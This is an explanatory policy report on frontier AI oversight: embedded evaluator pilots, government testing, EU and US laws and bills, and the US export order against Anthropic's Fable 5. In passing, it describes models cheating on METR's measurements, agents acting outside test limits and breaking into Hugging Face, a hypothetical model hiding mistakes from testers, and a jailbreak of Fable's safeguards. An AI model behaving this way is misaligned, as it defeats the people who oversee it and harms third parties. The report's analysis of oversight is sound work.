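Before the autumn of 2026, a developer could often decide what the public learned from an outside test. METR noted in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

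The private negotiations went less smoothly. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the sources said Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

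Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

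The companies' concern about secrets is legitimate, but the evidence for a finding often includes those secrets. To show that a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes, for example, an evaluator may have to describe the training method. If the company removes the description, readers have to take the finding on trust. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, but none of them has the power to make companies agree to these requests.

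In September, Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, it can withhold approval of Faculty's reports, and Faculty will have less freedom to publish than evaluators Anthropic already knows.

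### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The Apollo agreement is the most ambitious of the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo had already set out, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue:

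1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model has never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning that led towards subversion.

Apollo will test these claims in two stages. It can see relevant code, datasets and records of reinforcement learning, and can query copies of models saved during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

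Mowshowitz quotes similar rules on what Apollo may publish. Apollo will write two reports that give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

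The rules on staff are stricter. Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can propose others. If someone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI first. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that managers ignored a warning in May, for example, Apollo would have to find the warning in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This is better than silence, but the engineer would have to accept that OpenAI will probably hear about the conversation. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks earlier over how they had handled sensitive information.

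METR's agreement is narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitors, but have not settled its scope.

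Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest terms for this kind of access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

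Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but none of the pilots comes close to providing it. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could see OpenAI's Slack, where employees discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded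 evaluator's main job.

OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet agreed on standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Companies rarely begin by showing outsiders everything, but "employee-like" was OpenAI's own phrase, and Altman did not say that it would take years to provide such access.

The disagreement with Apollo became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research director, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still under way, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Chen said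 evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts, its monitors and its staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If Meinke's description is accurate, it limits what Apollo can conclude about the four claims. Apollo might find that one stage of one model's training contained no incentive for subversion, but it could not say the same about the rest of that model's training, and it would know even less about what OpenAI's models had done in internal use. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be a poor result for four months' work, but if Apollo explains which missing records prevented a conclusion, a legislature would know what to require.

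### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, have been testing frontier models for longer than any embedded evaluator. UK AISI belongs to a government department, while CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. Neither has a general legal power to demand a model. OpenAI describes its agreements with both as voluntary, so either side can presumably stop cooperating.

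An executive order of June 2026 changed this only slightly. It provides for early government access to any "covered frontier model", a label that depends on a classified assessment of the model's cyber abilities. Quartz (2026) reports that, by its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI wanted CAISI to lead the evaluations and worried about confusion over the National Security Agency's role. It is unusual for a company to prefer a particular evaluator, but CAISI already had the expertise and a working relationship with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

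UK AISI tests models just before release. In an early account of its approach, it also planned to test models during training if they beat the previous best, and to re-examine released models after major updates or new discoveries by others. This timing is sensible, but UK AISI still needs the developer to supply the model and allow enough time for testing.

OpenAI says that government testing has produced real security improvements, citing joint work on safeguards against biological misuse and end-to-end security tests of its products. Since the company chose these examples, they are decent evidence that testers can help a developer that wants to fix a problem, but not of what happens when a developer is unwilling.

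OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber attack on the safeguards they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test that version, and that OpenAI released it anyway. UK AISI had the expertise to check the fix and the backing of a government, but it could not make OpenAI delay the release.

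In June 2026, the US administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and open access one customer at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The administration cited security concerns, and it's hard to tell how much CAISI's testing contributed to the request.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group, thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private one, since there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers don't need a developer's contracts to survive, so they can risk annoying it. But as long as access remains voluntary, a developer that dislikes their findings can give them less access next time.

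### Whether findings change decisions

At OpenAI, better access led to better information, but it is much less clear that the information changed what the company did. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause eight days before METR and Redwood published their report, and restarted its largest run two days afterwards. Its managers probably knew the main findings earlier, because they had commented on the text. Even so, nobody outside the company can trace either decision to the investigation.

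Evaluators also depend on the developers they are judging. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR takes great care over its independence, but it admitted considering the effect on future invitations. Most evaluators will do the same, since one who offends every developer will have nothing left to evaluate. Legal rights of access and funding from other sources would reduce this dependence.

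The state of evaluation science is a harder problem to solve, because even an evaluator with perfect access may not know what to look for. Apollo concedes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment, so nobody can be sure how to test for one. OpenAI has written that the field is unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason in ways people can't read. Ordinary measurements have become difficult too. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating.

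The tests can also go wrong. UK AISI once gave models a simulated network to attack, with live internet access so they could download tools. It later identified 19 occasions on which models had acted outside the limits it intended. OpenAI disclosed that two of these involved an OpenAI model. A developer could reasonably cite this as a reason to restrict outsiders tightly, although OpenAI's own record with Hugging Face is considerably worse.

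Apollo argues that evaluators can build the science gradually, starting with small pilot studies, and that they can't learn to assess training runs without seeing any. This is a persuasive argument for running the pilots, but less so for relying on their results. A company could cite an early, inconclusive assessment as proof that independent experts have checked its models, and most readers won't look up what the experts were allowed to check.

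An embedded evaluator also has no authority to stop anything. Apollo warns in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that if findings have little influence on decisions, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much". Apollo and most others who want inside access usually answer that evaluators don't need that authority, because their findings enable others to act.

There is some evidence for this. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It isn't clear how much of the case rests on what METR and Redwood found, and Hugging Face would have reported its break-in without them. But a prosecutor can do more with an outside account of what 1,200 agents did than with a company's apology. Apollo's chief executive, Marius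 Hobbhahn, has also testified about misaligned AI in the US Senate, where experience of testing the models presumably helped.

Published findings may help a developer's staff more than they help regulators. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can cite one in an argument with managers without leaking anything. Findings are less useful to customers, who would need to know which product a finding concerns and whether the developer has fixed the problem. Redactions can remove that information. A large business also seems unlikely to give up a useful model because an evaluator could not reach a conclusion.

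Transluce's agreement could give its findings a more direct influence on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take its concerns directly to the committee. If Transluce finds a serious flaw in an internal model, the committee will hear about it even if the public never does, and could refuse to let OpenAI release the model.

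## The case for binding law

Nearly everything described so far depends on a company's consent. OpenAI chose its evaluators and decided what they could see. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without needing anyone's agreement, and the companies that signed the White House accord face no penalty for ignoring it. Supporters of binding law think all three cases show the weakness of relying on consent. A law covers every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that would never volunteer, and it still applies when a new chief executive takes over or a rival pulls ahead. A developer that breaks it can lose money, and under some of the bills before Congress its managers could go to prison.

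The argument holds even if officials don't understand AI better than developers do, because a legislature can make a company hire people who understand it, open its records to them and send their findings to a regulator. Legislators also have a better claim than a company's managers to decide how much danger the public should bear. Many Americans seem to want legislators to do more. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

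Current laws are much more modest than the argument for them. Most require disclosure, and none makes a developer get permission before releasing a model.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act probably gives officials stronger powers over frontier models than any other law now in force. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold.

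A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Its signatories agree, for example, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

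The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also "request" that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

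These powers have gaps. The Commission does not approve models before release, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025. The duties apply to models on the European market, so a model used only for a company's internal research may not be covered. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe if it is willing to give up the sales. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how boldly the Commission will use them.

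Britain has no comparable law. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the intention in that year's King's Speech, but it has not introduced a frontier AI bill. UK AISI's testing therefore remains voluntary for developers.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. When they release the model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

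Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments of that risk in each release report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not give any official the power to delay a release.

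SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own framework. But the company can still rewrite the framework, and could delete a promise to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

California added two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors. They address who counts as an independent auditor, which the White House accord left open.

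New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, and it too gives nobody the power to stop a model. But it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal bill's sponsors count SB 315 among the "closely related" state laws that their bill would displace.

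California's suit against OpenAI in November should show more about how aggressively a state will act. Even if the state won, SB 53's penalties would cost a large developer very little unless the court found a great many violations.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but it has a detailed bill before it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In a statement published by Trahan's office, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin called the agents' escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

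The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet every requirement of the tier below.

| Tier | Size over 36 months | Main duties |
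| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any | A report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A risk framework that meets federal minimum standards; a yearly compliance audit; quarterly reports on risks from internal use; registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

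Unlike California's law, the federal proposal includes minimum standards, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set. A developer could still revise its framework, but not below those standards. The yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework.

Assessors of the largest developers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. They would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, for internal models as well as released ones, and would report to the government at least every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. Apollo, METR and OpenAI's other outside evaluators have no comparable access rights or reporting arrangements.

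If an assessor finds that a developer's monitors miss a dangerous kind of behaviour, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill penalises developers that hire no assessor, withhold access, or omit or falsify required reports, but it sets no explicit penalty for ignoring the assessor's advice. Unless the Under Secretary's rules require more, a developer could respond on time and leave the problem unfixed.

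At that point only an emergency order could stop it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's training, internal use or release if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk", which broadly means a present or impending danger on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The order could apply to frontier developers of any size. Federal or state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per day for each ordinary violation.

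The incident reports would have helped less with the Hugging Face attack than Houchin's remark suggests. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' messages in May but did not understand them, so the period would probably not have started then. By the time OpenAI had traced the July attack to its own agents, it was about to disclose the attack anyway. The regular assessments would have been more likely to catch the problem, if an assessor had asked about the messages.

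Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another co-sponsor, pushed for language on containment and a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. By 18 November, however, its list of co-sponsors had grown to 11, from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

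### Federal law as a ceiling or a floor

The most contested part of the bill is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A federal ceiling would bar states from demanding more of a developer than Congress does, while a federal floor would displace only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force.

Industry wants federal law to limit how far states can regulate AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

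Those totals cover every kind of state AI law, but the patchwork of laws on catastrophic risk is much smaller. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the preemption clause targets. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's 15-day deadline. Handling different forms and definitions costs money, but that is a much smaller problem than one state requiring what another forbids.

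Previous attempts to set a federal ceiling on state AI laws did badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes how the White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework that called for broad preemption and opposed any new federal body to regulate AI generally.

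Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, published in June, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes one safety group as saying the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also objected.

The July bill limited preemption to transparency, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge then backed it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The narrower clause had no expiry date, however. It also appears to leave a gap. The ban on state rules would start when the bill became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. For much of that year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework rules while the federal ones did not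 yet apply. (The clause bars "new substantive obligations", and a court could read "new" as sparing existing laws, though the sponsors evidently did not intend that.)

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December, and Trahan may proceed without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so the status of particular state laws remains unclear.

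A federal floor would leave a state free to respond to the next accident before Congress did. It would also lead to many legal disputes. For example, if a state required a different kind of audit from the federal one, a court might have to decide whether the state's audit was more protective or merely different. I think most supporters of strict regulation would accept such disputes, and most of the industry would not.

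### Bills to pause development

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which would halt the most advanced AI development first and leave the detailed rules for later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold it would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or deploy one that was not already public.

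The ban on superintelligence would remain after the temporary pause ended. According to The Standard, the House bill defines an AI as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most fields, or if it could wipe out humanity or strip it of power. The bill would also restrict systems that might help someone build such an AI. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

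The FRONTIER Act lets development continue unless an official finds an imminent danger. Under the Sanders and Casar bills, development would stop until officials were ready to supervise it. This would keep regulators from learning of a danger too late, since no new frontier models would be developed during the pause. But the length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could hire. A president could prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty, or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

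The ban's definition of superintelligence will also cause problems. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents have already broken into secured systems. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models that few people would call superintelligent.

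Others in Congress have proposed something in between. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

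Lieu's bill shows how easily a law can miss its target. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which preceded the bill by days, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. The Sanders and Casar bills had gone to committees, and Lieu wanted his passed before the current Congress ended in January, when all unfinished bills expire. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate, but they would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto. The next Congress could plausibly pass a version of the FRONTIER Act, but probably not a pause.

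### One developer under each law

An imaginary American developer earned $500 million three years ago, $1 billion two years ago and $2 billion last year. It has spent $6 billion on AI over those three years. In February 2027 it finishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which it plans to sell in the United States and Europe.

Training the model took three times the compute threshold in the California and New York laws and thirty times the European one, so all three laws apply. The developer's revenue also makes it a large developer under both state laws. The table also shows what the developer would have to do if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, with its duties fully in effect, or the Sanders and Casar bills.

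| Law | What the developer owes | Largest penalty | Who could block the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of turnover, here $60 million | The Commission, in Europe only |
| California's SB 53 | A framework, a release report, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody |
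| FRONTIER Act (not law) | The duties of a large developer, including a yearly audit | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce, if the danger is imminent |
| Sanders and Casar bills (not law) | It could not have trained the model during the pause | Fines and up to 20 years in prison | The pause would already have done so |

The developer would not need a licensed assessor under the FRONTIER Act, because its revenue over 36 months is $3.5 billion, below the $5 billion threshold for a very large developer. If it earned $3 billion the following year, its three-year total would rise to $6 billion, and it would need an assessor if its AI spending had also reached $10 billion. A company that earned a steady $2 billion a year would already meet the revenue test.

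Suppose that a week before the launch, the developer's testers find that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from them. The developer's framework calls for more testing in such cases, but managers want to launch on time. They could ignore the framework and launch in the United States on schedule, though California's attorney general can seek a penalty afterwards. They could also amend the framework first, explain why, and still launch there on schedule, perhaps without breaking any promise.

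The Commission has more scope to intervene, but it would need to know about the problem, which the developer's documentation or an employee might reveal. It could then open an evaluation and request changes or a withdrawal from the European market. Even a quick decision would probably come after the launch, and the developer could keep using the model internally and selling it outside that market.

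Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could block the release in the United States if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a model that sometimes hides mistakes may not meet that standard. The yearly auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, though perhaps months later. So managers who are determined to launch can do so despite the developer's duties to several governments.

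### Objections to these laws

Compute thresholds are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but they are crude. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. The later model would be just as dangerous but fall outside the American thresholds. The European threshold would still cover it, along with many models that would be unremarkable by then.

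Legislators can reply that the threshold can be updated. The Commission can change the European threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California requires an annual review of its definitions. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, handles this badly. It requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms when setting the threshold but allows only increases, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold too would be an easy fix.

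A more serious objection is that disclosure does not restrain anyone. A developer can describe a reckless plan accurately, follow it and comply with most of SB 53. Disclosure is still useful because it gives other people something to act on, and a published framework can support a lawsuit. But SB 53's penalties are too small to restrain developers much. For the imaginary developer, a $1 million fine is about four hours' revenue. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties are much heavier, and a single violation lasting 60 days could cost as much as the maximum European fine. However, they apply more clearly to missing reports and breaches of a framework than to inadequate safeguards.

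Regulators may also lack the staff to use what they receive. The June draft of the federal bill would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill contains no such funding. It would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. The Under Secretary would then have to license assessors and review every developer's incident reports, while the bill's fees would cover only the cost of registration.

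Supporters would answer that private assessors do most of the technical work at the developers' expense. The government would then need fewer officials, but they would still have to be able to tell a competent assessor from one that defers to developers. The largest developers would choose their own assessors from a licensed list, and assessors would be immune from most lawsuits if they missed a catastrophic risk. But the threat of losing a licence would give assessors a reason to be rigorous, provided the Under Secretary had enough staff to investigate. There may also be too few qualified assessors. The bill allows for this by starting the duty a year after the first licensed assessor is ready to take on work, so slow licensing would delay the strongest part of the law.

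Finally, critics worry that regulation entrenches the largest companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte said that his bill concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models", and its tiers mostly match that description. A company needs an annual audit only if it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and such a company can afford an auditor. The objection is stronger against a pause, because companies with strong models already on the market could keep selling them, while a newcomer could not release a better or safer one.

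## The case for using powers governments already have

The bills in Congress may never pass, and the state laws mostly require disclosure. But governments also have older powers over companies of every kind. They control exports, choose their own suppliers, investigate misleading claims and can direct industry in an emergency. Some officials think these powers are enough to restrain a frontier developer. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls at the US Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July 2026 that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

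His department had used one of those tools a month earlier, and Anthropic had responded by taking its two most capable models offline worldwide.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards against hacking. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

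Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the government heard about it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

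The call may have mattered less than its timing suggests. Axios found that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. It trusted Anthropic less after the company gave an earlier version of Mythos to more organisations than officials had approved, including a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of links to China. Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role, but he told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and reflected the government's own evaluation of the risk.

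The two sides agree that Anthropic declined to pull the models voluntarily on 12 June, and differ mostly over who was being unreasonable. Officials said they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Dario Amodei had refused to act and that the administration issued the order reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026).

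Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Violations could lead to criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access.

The government feared that hostile actors would use the jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model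 deployments". Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

Anthropic later tested eight models on the most serious example in Amazon's report, in which Fable had written code to exploit a vulnerability. All eight could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models and described the test. The government has not published a technical case. An administration official told Axios that Mythos had passed a bar that other models had not, but that claim concerns what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely. That is a reasonable worry, but Amazon's jailbreak was poor evidence that such a failure was imminent.

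Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and the first talks ended without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. He found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

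In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to be withdrawn.

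The government may have gained more from what Anthropic promised next. Anthropic agreed to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards too. It also agreed to supply staff and computing power for the tests and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly do so while investors feared another shutdown. An official with power over exports therefore obtained something close to the pre-deployment testing that Congress has never required.

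### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, according to the legal publication Just Security, but applying one to the use of an AI model was new.

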